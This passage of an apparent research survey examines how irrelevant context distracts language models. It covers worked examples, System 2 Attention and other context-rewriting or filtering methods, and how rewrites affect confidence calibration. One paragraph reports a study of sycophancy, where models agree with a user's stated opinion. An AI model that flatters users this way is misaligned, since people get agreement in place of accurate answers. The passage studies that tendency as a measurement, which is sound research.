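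The two tests probably gave different results mainly because their distractors differ. The same model, GPT-3.5, largely disregarded the sentences in GSM-IC but made many errors on the more misleading ones that Jiang and colleagues wrote. They suggest that GSM-IC's sentences are easy to disregard because they have little to do with the topic and no close logical connection to the rest of the problem. On their own problems, chain-of-thought prompts with ten worked examples did hardly better than telling the model to work step by step with no examples. Seeing a solution leave out an irrelevant detail, such as four peaches, is little help in deciding how to treat a more misleading one, such as five small kiwis.

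Llama3-8B and Phi-3 are also small, which may partly explain the result. Other experiments, described below, suggest that small models learn the wrong thing from examples more often. The number of examples explains less, because eight examples from different problems should show the general rule better than one does, unless the longer prompt itself hurts performance. Ambiguity in GSM-NoOp cannot fully account for the result either. Even if a problem leaves unclear whether to subtract donated loaves, eight solutions that ignore such clauses show how the test's designers intend them to be read.

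### Examples that show what matters

Examples worked better in the grade-prediction test by Gema and colleagues. Models that reasoned for longer gave too much weight to sleep and stress, and adding examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this.

Unlike the example about Elsa's apples, these examples give the model information that the request lacks, because a few real grades are evidence of how strongly sleep predicts grades among a particular group of students. In the kiwi problem, the wording settles what is relevant, so other problems add no information about it. The grades result is therefore good evidence that examples can correct mistaken assumptions about a task, but weaker evidence that they make a model better at ignoring distractors in general.

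It would be useful if such examples helped models ignore distractors, because longer reasoning often makes distraction worse. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model in this analysis. Without distractors, longer reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks, Musique and a retail tool-use test. But whether a passage is relevant in these benchmarks depends on the question, so examples from other questions may not help as much as they did with the grades.

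### A general habit or the look of one distractor

A small set of examples always fits more than one rule. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a report on tasks that larger models do worse, includes a clear case called Hindsight Neglect. The model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, which depends on the bet's expected value. In every example in the prompt, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose, but the test questions didn't follow this pattern. Small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones learned to judge a bet by its outcome and consistently got the test questions wrong.

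Newer models mostly avoid this mistake. Gema and colleagues ran the same task, and another with misleading examples, on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and most of the models had nearly perfect accuracy however long they reasoned. The tasks had been public for two years by then, which may have helped.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, ran an experiment that comes close to separating a general habit from a response to appearances. The task was to label a sentence as positive or negative, given 32 examples in the prompt. The researchers reversed the meaning of examples, usually by adding a negation, and changed the labels so that they were still correct. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). They then tested the models on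 ordinary sentences and on sentences edited in the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent with none of the examples edited and with all 32 edited.

| Model | Ordinary sentences | Edited sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 56.9 | 48.0 → 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 80.8 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0 → 92.1 | 39.2 → 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 → 99.4 | 96.7 → 99.8 |

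Llama-2-7B became much better at sentences that looked like its examples but ended up only slightly better than chance on the others. It had evidently learned something about how the edited sentences looked and applied it where it didn't belong. The two large models improved on edited sentences and did almost as well as before on ordinary ones, while the smallest model got worse at both. Negations differ from distractors because they change the right answer, but a prompt full of distractor examples could cause the same problem. A small model might learn to ignore any sentence about another person, even when the answer depends on it.

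Varied examples should make this less likely. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Meta's LLaMA-7B reached 95.4% accuracy on the sentiment task with eight different examples, and 82.0% with one example repeated eight times. Distractors would have to vary in position, subject and how closely they resemble the facts the problem needs. Resemblance is probably the hardest to get right. *DAGGER* (2026), which introduces a test of arithmetic in Bangla, uses distractors about the same sort of object as the question, but attached to a different person or situation. Superficial cues can't separate these from the needed facts, though they often can in GSM-IC. Lucy's problem is a partial exception, because her mother's rent is in dollars like everything else. A rule learned from Liz's peaches, such as ignoring other kinds of object, would not remove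 the rent.

Training seems to teach models to ignore distractors more generally than prompting does. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on GSM-DC problems with many distractors improved even on problems unlike those in the training data, whereas five worked examples in the prompt had not stopped models from using extraneous quantities.

### When the examples do harm

Qiu and colleagues also put distractors into the examples for arithmetic problems. In one illustration, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 also gives the weight of the marbles before and after, which doesn't change the solution or answer. They used 16 examples and varied how many had distractors. The set-up implies that the test problems had no distractors, so the experiment measures any harm from including distractors in the examples when the models don't need help ignoring them.

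On the harder problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% with no altered examples to 45.1% with half of them altered and 28.2% with all of them altered. The 13B version stayed at about 56%, and the 70B version rose from 53.4% to 55.9%. On the simpler problems, the 70B version's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.1%, and the 7B version's also fell. Shi and colleagues found no such drop, but they used one example with an obviously unrelated sentence, and a much larger model than Llama-2-7B. Sixteen examples with weights worked into the story may have made it harder for the smaller model to identify which numbers the solutions used.

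Newer models lost less in a similar test on logic puzzles, where Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to eight examples and shuffled the order of the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5-14B from 74.5% to 67.6%, but Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. The shuffling may have caused some of these losses.

Search results are a more practical source of distractors. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tested Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions, with passages from a search engine added to the prompt. The model correctly answered who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* when it had no passage. It answered incorrectly when given a passage about an actor called Jason who had played a character called Cooper.

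The prompts contained four to six worked examples. In some prompts, the examples also had passages, taken from the top of the search results, the bottom, or a mixture of both. When the test questions came with random passages, the model did better if its examples had no passages. Even when the test questions came with the top search result, the model scored on average more than two points higher with these examples than with examples that also had the top result.

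Yoran and colleagues conclude that including passages in the examples encourages the model to rely on irrelevant ones. This makes sense if most of the example passages were useful, because the model would then repeatedly see solutions that agree with their passages. But none of the prompts included a random passage in an example, and even a low-ranked search result may contain something useful. The experiment therefore shows the danger of examples in which the extra text matters, but doesn't test examples with plainly irrelevant passages. After training on about 1,000 questions, with random passages included in the mixture, the model did about as well with random passages as a model trained and tested without any.

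Examples can themselves be distracting, because they add text that isn't about the question. In some settings in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when examples retrieved from the model's training problems replaced random ones. The retrieved problems were hard ones that the model had solved only some of the time, so their solutions were long. The paper attributes the drop to the length of the prompt and to the examples distracting the model from the problem, but notes that the retrieved examples may also have been of lower quality. A user who chooses the most confusing distractor problems as examples runs the same risks.

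### How the number of examples changes calibration

Shi, Mirzadeh, Qiu, Yoran and their colleagues compared accuracy but did not report how the altered examples changed confidence. The evidence on how examples affect calibration comes from prompts without distractors.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to eight and used the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. The table shows LLaMA-30B's results on four of their eight tasks. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

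| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 60.7%, 0.083 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 96.4%, 0.112 | 96.4%, 0.080 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 37.0%, 0.261 | 83.0%, 0.043 | 82.1%, 0.049 | 85.5%, 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.6%, 0.048 | 58.9%, 0.232 | 64.4%, 0.283 | 65.3%, 0.289 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 38.6%, 0.036 | 56.1%, 0.231 | 64.8%, 0.206 | 66.2%, 0.191 |

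A single example raised accuracy on all eight tasks but worsened calibration on six of them. Zhang and colleagues say that calibration usually worsens over the first few examples and then improves. SST-2 fits this pattern well, but on CommonsenseQA, ECE was still six times its starting value with eight examples.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and these two tasks differ in that respect. With one example, the model was right on 93% of the SST-2 sentences. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163. The rest must be underconfidence, and overall the model was more accurate than its probabilities implied. On CommonsenseQA, Zhang and colleagues found consistent overconfidence with four examples. The accuracy and ECE figures imply a mean confidence of about 0.93, up from no more than 0.40 without examples.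 Four examples therefore raised accuracy by 29 points and confidence by more than 50.

Some of that increase may come from written reasoning rather than the examples themselves. The examples for the question-answering tasks included explanations, so the model wrote an explanation before its answer, which tends to raise the answer's probability. One question was what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralyzed, and the right option was "analyse." LLaMA-30B wrote that a paralyzed person could go somewhere to see things, and chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.97. The 7B model made the same choice with a probability of 0.50. Adding examples also increased the number of high-confidence wrong answers on CommonsenseQA.

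Newer models show a milder version of the pattern. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that accuracy usually rose as they added examples, while ECE improved only slightly and on some tasks got worse. The choice of examples mattered more than the number. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, average ECE was 0.257 with random examples and 0.183 with examples similar to the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was better calibrated, and the difference was smaller, with an average ECE of 0.122 with random examples and 0.102 with similar ones.

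If these results carry over to distractors, examples that contain distractors could raise accuracy but leave the model just as overconfident, or more so. The CommonsenseQA result is the most relevant, because its examples include written reasoning, as those in arithmetic prompts do. But LLaMA-30B is an old model that was not trained to follow instructions, and the first example probably did a lot to show it what sort of answer to give. A current model already gives that sort of answer without an example, so its confidence may change less.

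### Examples and doubt

An example with a correct solution and no sign of doubt can't show a model when to be unsure. If a prompt contains eight such examples, they fit the rule "be certain when the answer is right," but they fit "be certain" equally well, because none has a wrong answer that would distinguish the two rules. Adding distractors to the problems doesn't change this, because each solution still correctly ignores the distractor without hesitation. The model may come to treat ignoring information as routine, and if it then ignores a fact it needs, its answer may look just as certain.

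Examples could instead include a stated confidence that varies. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) tested this on GPT-3 with between 1 and 50 arithmetic examples. The confidence in each example reflected how often GPT-3 got that type of problem right. The model's stated confidence was visibly miscalibrated with few examples. Its calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 it was close to that of versions trained on more than 2,500. A person choosing the confidence levels by hand would probably give low confidence to problems that people find hard, which may not be the ones the model gets wrong.

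Shorter prompts have had mixed results. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) compared 17 ways of asking for confidence across 11 models and ten sets of questions. Including five examples with hand-picked confidence scores made larger models' scores more reliable but small models' scores less reliable. The best prompt for large models combined five examples with a fuller description of what the score means and a request for the probability of being correct. With that prompt, their scores differed from their accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. Some models, especially the smallest, often repeated a score from the examples, so Yang, Tsai and Yamada removed every answer whose score matched an example's, including any that matched by coincidence. They also found that larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate,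 rather than because they were less confident.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on three newer models, giving each model three examples. On GSM8K, the Brier score improved slightly for all three, from 0.0455 to 0.0429 for Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, it worsened for all three, from 0.246 to 0.272 for Qwen3-8B. Three examples are far fewer than the 25 that GPT-3 needed, and may do little more than show the models which numbers to write.

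Dhar and colleagues used ordinary examples in the prompt to estimate the model's reliability. While processing the prompt, the model assigns a probability to each example's label using only the text before it, so the examples also serve as a small test with known answers. A separate network, trained on other models and tasks, combines the results of this test with the model's confidence in its new answer to produce a corrected confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with random examples, this reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.045. The prompt evidently contained information about how often the model was wrong that the model's own confidence did not reflect. If the examples contained distractors, the same test could show how often they mislead the model. The method covers only classification and is difficult to extend to open-ended answers.

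A better set of examples with distractors might state 98% confidence in the answer to the problem about Elsa's apples, and perhaps 60% for a problem with a doubtful clause, such as the loaves "we plan to donate." The model could then learn that its confidence should depend on how clear it is which facts matter. But it might just learn to state lower confidence whenever a problem contains an extra sentence. That could reduce overconfidence on problems with distractors without helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

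## Having the model rewrite the context before answering

In context rewriting, a model first rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant material, then answers from the new version alone. This removes the distractor, whereas an instruction or a worked example leaves it in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. However, if the rewrite also drops something important, nothing in the new prompt shows that it is missing, and the model may confidently solve the wrong problem.

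### System 2 Attention

The best-known form of context rewriting is System 2 Attention. Weston and Sukhbaatar took the name from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They argue that a model's attention mechanism gives some weight to nearly everything in the context, which makes anything mentioned there more likely to appear in the answer. In one example, they asked three models where San Jose's mayor was born. All three answered Saratoga when the question came after two sentences about Saratoga, California, and Sunnyvale when it came after a few sentences about Sunnyvale.

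The method calls the same model twice:

1. **Rewriting.** The prompt contains the user's whole text and asks the model to extract the part that isn't opinion, so that this part alone would be good context for an unbiased answer. The model puts its output under two headings, one for the context and one for the question.
2. **Answering.** A new prompt contains only the extracted context and question, followed by the line "Answer in an unbiased way." The original text doesn't appear in it.

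Weston and Sukhbaatar separated the context from the question because some models otherwise failed to copy all the necessary context or forgot to include the question. LLaMA-2-70B-chat, the model in their experiments, did only slightly worse on short trivia questions without the separation.

They tried the method on three tasks. The first used 200 trivia prompts in which the user also suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one or rejects the right one, always adding "but I'm really not sure." GPT-4 graded the answers. The "oracle" condition left the user's comment out of the prompt, so its results show roughly what a perfect rewrite would achieve.

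| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of loss restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question with the user's comment | 62.8% | |
| The same, plus "Answer in an unbiased way" | 71.7% | 46% |
| Rewrite, with the original text kept as well | 74.5% | 61% |
| Rewrite alone | 80.3% | 91% |
| Question without the comment (oracle) | 82.0% | |

With only 200 prompts, the remaining gap of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the rewriting, since dropping the request for an unbiased answer reduced it only slightly. Telling the model to think step by step, without rewriting, gave worse results.

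These numbers concern opinions, which differ from irrelevant facts because a user's guess sometimes helps. When the user suggested the right answer, the model did better than in the oracle condition. Rewriting the context removed that advantage along with the harm from wrong suggestions.

*SWAY* (2026) instead leaves the user's opinion in the prompt and has the model consider both the possibility that the user's premise is true and the possibility that it is false before answering. This reduced a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, to near zero, and the models still responded to factual evidence. However, Claude Haiku overcorrected on some tests and tended to disagree with the user. A plain instruction to disregard the premise helped least when users expressed the most commitment to it.

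In Weston and Sukhbaatar's second task, the model had to comment on an argument accompanied by a remark such as "I like this argument" or "I didn't write this argument." GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each response from −5 to 5, and the objectivity score was 5 minus the absolute value of that rating. Responses scored 2.23 with the remark, 3.0 in the oracle condition and 3.82 after the model rewrote the context, and their quality barely differed.

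A rewrite that beats the oracle has removed more than the added remark, so beating it isn't necessarily a success. In one example, the user asks for a brief comment on a sarcastic argument that renewable energy will "apparently" solve all our energy needs overnight. The rewrite drops "apparently" and replaces the request with questions about the limitations of renewable energy. The response might be objective, but it would answer a question the user didn't ask.

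Only the third task strictly tests distractor context. It uses GSM-IC and prompts the model to extract the "related and useful" part of the text. In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has 3 times as many and then adds 10, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and answered that Mary has 328 pieces of candy. After rewriting the problem without Max, it correctly answered 25. With rewriting, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems with on-topic distractors and by about 12 points on those with random ones.

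Weston and Sukhbaatar measured accuracy but not confidence, and they didn't count how often the rewrites lost information. They noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying mistakes, such as cutting off the end of a long poem. Current models copy far more reliably than LLaMA-2, so this failure should be rarer now, but deciding what to copy is harder than copying it.

### Finding the distractor, then deleting it

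Later methods judge relevance and rewrite the problem in separate steps. Jiang and colleagues call their version "analysis to filtration." In the analysis stage, GPT-3.5 breaks a problem into clauses, labels each as relevant or irrelevant with a reason, and identifies the irrelevant information. The prompt includes worked examples of this analysis, largely written by the model itself. In the filtration stage, the model receives a new prompt with the problem and the irrelevant information it identified, and rewrites the problem without that information. A simple text search couldn't find the sentence to remove, because the model usually summarized it instead of quoting it. Finally, the model solves the filtered problem.

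The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the distractor, then with filtering. The figure in brackets is for the original problems, which had no distractor.

| Prompting style | GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer without reasoning | 18.5 → 21.8 (29.4) | 14.9 → 18.1 (21.8) |
| Chain of thought | 55.2 → 64.8 (77.8) | 50.2 → 74.9 (79.3) |
| Step by step with no example | 52.4 → 70.2 (77.5) | 52.0 → 71.0 (75.6) |
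| Least-to-most | 56.7 → 72.4 (75.9) | 56.8 → 69.9 (73.4) |

Filtering helped in all eight cases, whereas the plain instruction to ignore irrelevant information lowered accuracy in seven of them. In four of the six cases with written reasoning, filtering restored about 80% of the accuracy lost to the distractor.

Better detection explains little of this. The clause-by-clause analysis found 78.9% of the distractors, compared with 73% to 75% when Jiang and colleagues simply asked the model to name them. Deleting the distractors it finds seems to matter much more, since the model was often misled even by distractors it could name.

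In the analysis stage, the model found no irrelevant information in 18.9% of problems and named something other than the distractor in 2.2%. The distractors it missed look about as harmful as the rest. Jiang and colleagues argue that they were mostly harmless, because the model solved 45% to 57% of those problems anyway, but GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 50% to 57% of all the problems with distractors when it used the same prompting styles without filtering.

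The 2.2% figure is also less reassuring than it seems. Every problem in the dataset contained one distractor, so a model inclined to label something irrelevant usually had a correct choice available. In a problem without distractors, anything the model removed would be a needed fact. Jiang and colleagues didn't report how filtering affects the original problems or test problems with several distractors.

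*Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* describes I³C, a compromise that leaves the original problem intact. I³C splits the problem into conditions with at most one number each, and a small language model turns each condition into a vector. The method flags any condition whose similarity to the question or to the other conditions falls below 0.5. The main model then classifies each flagged condition as relevant or irrelevant to solving the problem, and these classifications go into an instruction placed above the problem in the prompt.

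Similarity scores alone aren't enough to identify irrelevant context. In one example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question asks for Steve's height. The scores flag both Mary's height and "He grows 6 inches" as possibly irrelevant, but deleting both would give 66 inches instead of 72.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo and hand-written worked examples, the added instruction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on two-step GSM-IC problems and 7.8 points on longer ones. It also raised accuracy on two benchmarks without deliberately added distractors, by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 9.2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of the benefit probably comes from making the model examine the problem more closely before solving it.

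Keeping the original text lets the model use a fact it wrongly called irrelevant, but also leaves in the distractor, which can still do harm. On Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia questions, keeping the original lowered the score by 5.8 points, but each prompt was only a short question and a comment, so there was little needed information for a rewrite to omit. In a long document, where the needed facts are harder to identify, keeping the original might well be the better choice.

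### Filters for search results

Most work on filtering since 2025 concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. Much of this work uses trained filters instead of prompts. A 2026 survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describes methods that keep useful sentences, summarize passages, or judge the evidence first and search the web again if it looks poor. In *EnComp*, Do, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each sentence by how much it contributes to the answer. Their filter matched the accuracy of the strongest alternative with 3.7 times less peak memory.

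Filtering search results is harder than removing a sentence from a word problem, because the answer may depend on facts from several documents. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) compared filters on five question sets, with 100 retrieved passages per question. Llama-3.1-8B got 42.3% right on average when it read all 100. Four existing filters reduced this to between 36.5% and 39.4%. The one closest to prompted rewriting, CompAct, has a language model summarize the passages in stages. It scored 39.4% and took 41 seconds per question, compared with about 2 seconds for reading everything.

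AttnComp, the new filter, raised accuracy to 44.2%. It runs the passages and the question through the first 13 layers of a language model and measures how much attention the question gives to each passage. It then adds passages, highest-scoring first, until they and a fixed instruction at the start together account for 95% of the attention. The filter is trained to put its attention on that instruction when no passage is relevant, so it can discard all 100 passages. Without this training, some irrelevant passages received a lot of attention.

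Prompted methods for cleaning up a context did poorly on NoisyBench. Perhaps this is because, as Lee and colleagues point out, these methods rely on language models, which the same noisy input can mislead. A passage that looks enough like evidence to mislead the model answering the question may also mislead the model filtering the context.

Adding steps can make results worse. Lee and colleagues also gave reasoning models a workflow with multi-step planning and tools such as a search engine and a calculator. The workflow improved results on clean prompts, but with distractors it did worse than the model alone. They found that the system drew partial conclusions from distractors and treated them as reliable in later steps, as it could do with a bad rewrite.

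### Why the final confidence leaves out the risk of a bad rewrite

Suppose a rewrite of the problem about Lucy's bank balance removes her mother's rent but also drops Lucy's deposit of 15 dollars. The answering call receives a problem in which Lucy has 65 dollars and withdraws 4, and it answers 61. A confidence of 0.99 would be reasonable for the rewritten problem, where 61 is correct, but 61 is the wrong answer to the user's original problem.

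If x is the original prompt and r is a possible rewrite, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(correct | r, x)

where the sum runs over all the rewrites that the model might produce. The final confidence is an estimate for just one r. It also comes from a call that doesn't have x, so the best it can estimate is whether the answer fits the rewrite.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 80% of rewrites are good, 10% lose a needed fact and 10% keep the distractor, with the following results.

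| Rewrite | Share of rewrites | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Contribution to the calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 80% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Loses a needed fact | 10% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.075 |
| Keeps the distractor | 10% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.038 |
| All | 100% | 0.82 | 0.933 | 0.113 |

The model is perfectly calibrated after a good rewrite, but overall it is overconfident by 11 points. Rewrites that drop facts cause about two-thirds of that gap, even though rewrites that leave in distractors are just as common, because a problem with a missing fact can still look complete and lead to a wrong answer.

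Rewriting could still be an improvement. If answering the original prompt directly gave an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.90, rewriting would raise accuracy by 12 points and reduce the calibration gap from 0.20 to 0.113. On a clean prompt, rewriting would make both accuracy and calibration worse. Suppose that answering directly gives an accuracy and a confidence of 0.95, and that 10% of rewrites lose a fact while the rest are good. Rewriting would then lower accuracy to 0.865 and mean confidence to only 0.94, creating a calibration gap of 0.075.

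Confidence in this example separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The example assumes that confidence drops slightly after a bad rewrite, which gives an AUROC of 0.87 if every answer within a row has the same confidence. If confidence were 0.95 after every rewrite, the gap would be 0.13 and the AUROC 0.5.

In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) provide evidence on whether confidence drops. They studied what they call silent evidence loss. In their example, a compressed travel guide omits the original's instruction to drive on the right. One model still answers "the right" because that is its default, so a check for changed answers doesn't detect the omission. Another model given the compressed guide answers "the left" because it has a different default.

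Lei and Liu deleted a sentence containing key evidence from a prompt and, separately, an unimportant sentence of the same length. In cases where neither deletion changed the answer, they compared how much each one lowered the probability of that answer. Deleting the key sentence lowered it more 53.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In these cases, a model's confidence in its answer was almost no indication of whether the evidence for it was still in the prompt.

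The result applies most directly to answers that stay the same when evidence is removed, some of which the model may know from its training. Lei and Liu also removed key words from the output of a real compression program and included cases where the answer changed. In 75% of cases, the probability of the original answer fell more than in the control. This drop is a more useful signal, but measuring it requires the model to answer from the fuller context as well.

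Their own detector works better. At the start of the answer, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the detector calculates how well these scores correlate before and after an edit. When the answer stayed the same, the detector identified the loss of key evidence 82.7% of the time. It might struggle with distractors, however, because it treats a change in the scores as a warning sign, and removing a distractor that was misleading the model should also change them.

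Comparing the answers to the original and rewritten prompts has a similar weakness. Agreement may mean that both prompts contain enough evidence, that the model relied on its memory both times, or that the rewrite kept the distractor. If the distractor caused an error in the original answer, a successful rewrite should make the two answers disagree.

#### Carrying the risk forward

A simple correction would multiply the final confidence by the chance that the rewrite was good. In the invented example this gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is 0.06 too low because bad rewrites still sometimes lead to right answers.

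Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success can also give the wrong result when their successes are linked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps succeed only when the same fair coin lands heads. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the probability that both succeed is 0.5. Rewriting and solving are probably linked too, since a long and intricate problem makes both harder.

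Asking the model to allow for earlier mistakes may not help much. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined models that stated their confidence in each step of a derivation and in the whole derivation so far. Confidence in the whole tracked confidence in the current step almost exactly, when it should have fallen as the chances of a mistake added up. According to the paper, steps after an error are also often valid deductions from a wrong value, as Lucy's 61 dollars would be. Allowing for earlier mistakes is harder still in System 2 Attention, because the answering call's prompt doesn't include the earlier step.

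A better design would pass an estimate of uncertainty along with the rewrite. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from estimating uncertainty afresh at each step. AttnComp is a partial example. It calculates confidence as 1 minus the attention on the fixed instruction, so confidence is high when the filter finds relevant passages and low when it finds none. On HotpotQA, questions with confidence below 0.1 had an average answer score of 0.13 out of 1, while those with confidence above 0.9 averaged 0.91.

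This confidence reflects the search results more than the filtering. It correlated with the answer score at 0.35 with filtering and 0.32 when the model read all the passages, so it was nearly as informative without filtering. Luo and colleagues also warn that it doesn't account for what the model already knows or how the model uses the passages.

### Averaging over several rewrites

A different way to include the risk of a bad rewrite is to produce several rewrites, answer from each one separately and average the probabilities:

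P(answer | x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(answer | rₖ)

where K is the number of rewrites. Suppose ten rewrites of Lucy's problem include eight good ones, which all lead to 76 dollars with a confidence of 0.95. One loses the deposit and leads to 61 with a confidence of 0.85, and one keeps the rent and leads to 66 with a confidence of 0.88. Ignoring the small probabilities that each call gives to the other answers, the average is 0.76 for 76 dollars, 0.088 for 66 and 0.085 for 61. A single rewrite would have had a one-in-five chance of producing a confident wrong answer. Averaging picks the right answer and shows some doubt.

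Averaging may even turn an overconfident model into an underconfident one. If the rewrites of most questions split this way, the averaged answer would nearly always be right, but confidence would stay around 0.76.

Averaging helps when the mistakes vary between rewrites of the same question. The invented figures of 80%, 10% and 10% don't show whether the mistakes vary. Every question might have a one-in-ten chance of losing a fact on each attempt, as in Lucy's case, or one question in ten might lose the same fact every time. If Lucy's problem were one of those, all ten rewrites would leave out the deposit, all ten calls would answer 61, and the average confidence would still be 0.85. If distractors also stayed in every rewrite of the questions they affect, averaging would leave overall accuracy at 0.82 and mean confidence at 0.933.

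Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, express the same point in terms of entropy. For a rewrite r followed by an answer y, the total uncertainty divides into two parts:

H(y | x) = H(y | r, x) + I(y; r | x)

The term H(y | r, x) is the uncertainty that remains once the rewrite is fixed, and it is the only part that a single answering call can show. The mutual information, I(y; r | x), is the uncertainty from not knowing which rewrite the model will produce. If each of Lucy's rewrites led to its answer with certainty, the first term would be zero and the second would be 0.92 bits, so all the uncertainty would come from the rewriting. If every rewrite omitted the deposit, both terms would be zero and the answer would still be wrong. Duan and colleagues note that an earlier step that always gives the same result adds no uncertainty to later ones.

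The method uses several samples at each step to estimate the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. On tests where models used an operating system or answered questions in several steps, it improved AUROC by 2.3 to 11 points over methods that treat each step separately. This shows that it separates right outcomes from wrong ones better, but not that answers given 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time.

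#### What averaging did in practice

The closest calibration results come from rewording questions that contain no distractors. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had small models reword multiple-choice questions ten times, then used the most common answer and treated its share of the votes as the confidence. The table compares this with asking once and using the token probabilities. Each row uses the rewording style with the best Brier score. The Brier score in this paper sums the errors over all answer options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

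| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 74.2% → 60.2% | 0.252 → 0.133 | 0.741 → 0.847 | 0.503 → 0.509 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 86.6% → 75.3% | 0.128 → 0.045 | 0.818 → 0.931 | 0.264 → 0.297 |
| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Challenge | 50.8% → 44.5% | 0.132 → 0.084 | 0.669 → 0.721 | 0.704 → 0.714 |
| Llama-2-13B, OpenBookQA | 41.8% → 42.8% | 0.168 → 0.095 | 0.650 → 0.730 | 0.723 → 0.729 |

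ECE improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and test, and AUROC improved in all nine. But accuracy fell in eight, and the Brier score got worse in seven. The models became better at signaling doubt partly because they made more mistakes, and the better calibration usually didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

Yang, Chen and Pitas suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. In one of their examples, the question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right answer is saliva. A wordier version introduces a distractor by adding that the changes happen "through enzyme secretion," which makes the wrong options, "enzymes in the stomach" and "enzymes in the small intestine," more attractive.

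Removing a distractor should help more than rewording a clean question, so averaging over rewrites might improve both accuracy and calibration. The models were also small and old, and newer ones would probably preserve meaning better. Still, the results give reason not to judge rewriting by ECE alone. They also suggest limiting the number of rewrites, since the Brier score was best at about five and slightly worse with more.

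#### When every rewrite makes the same mistake

Rewrites of the same prompt by the same model aren't independent. If the model treats five small kiwis as part of the calculation, it will probably keep them in every rewrite. If a needed exception in a contract looks like a side remark, most rewrites may leave it out. Averaging over rewrites can reveal mistakes that depend on chance, but these mistakes come from how the model judges relevance.

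Ambiguous prompts are a better case for averaging. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarifications of a question, answers the question with each one added, and measures ambiguity by how much the answers differ. In the problem about loaves that "we plan to donate," some clarifications could count the donated loaves and others could leave them out, and confidence in either answer would rightly fall. When the input is clear, the clarifications are empty and the measured ambiguity is close to zero. The same would happen if the model mistook an ambiguous prompt for a clear one.

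Rewrites from different models should share fewer mistakes than rewrites from a single model, though perhaps not many fewer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. The study tested answers, not rewrites, but models could easily share mistakes about which facts matter too.

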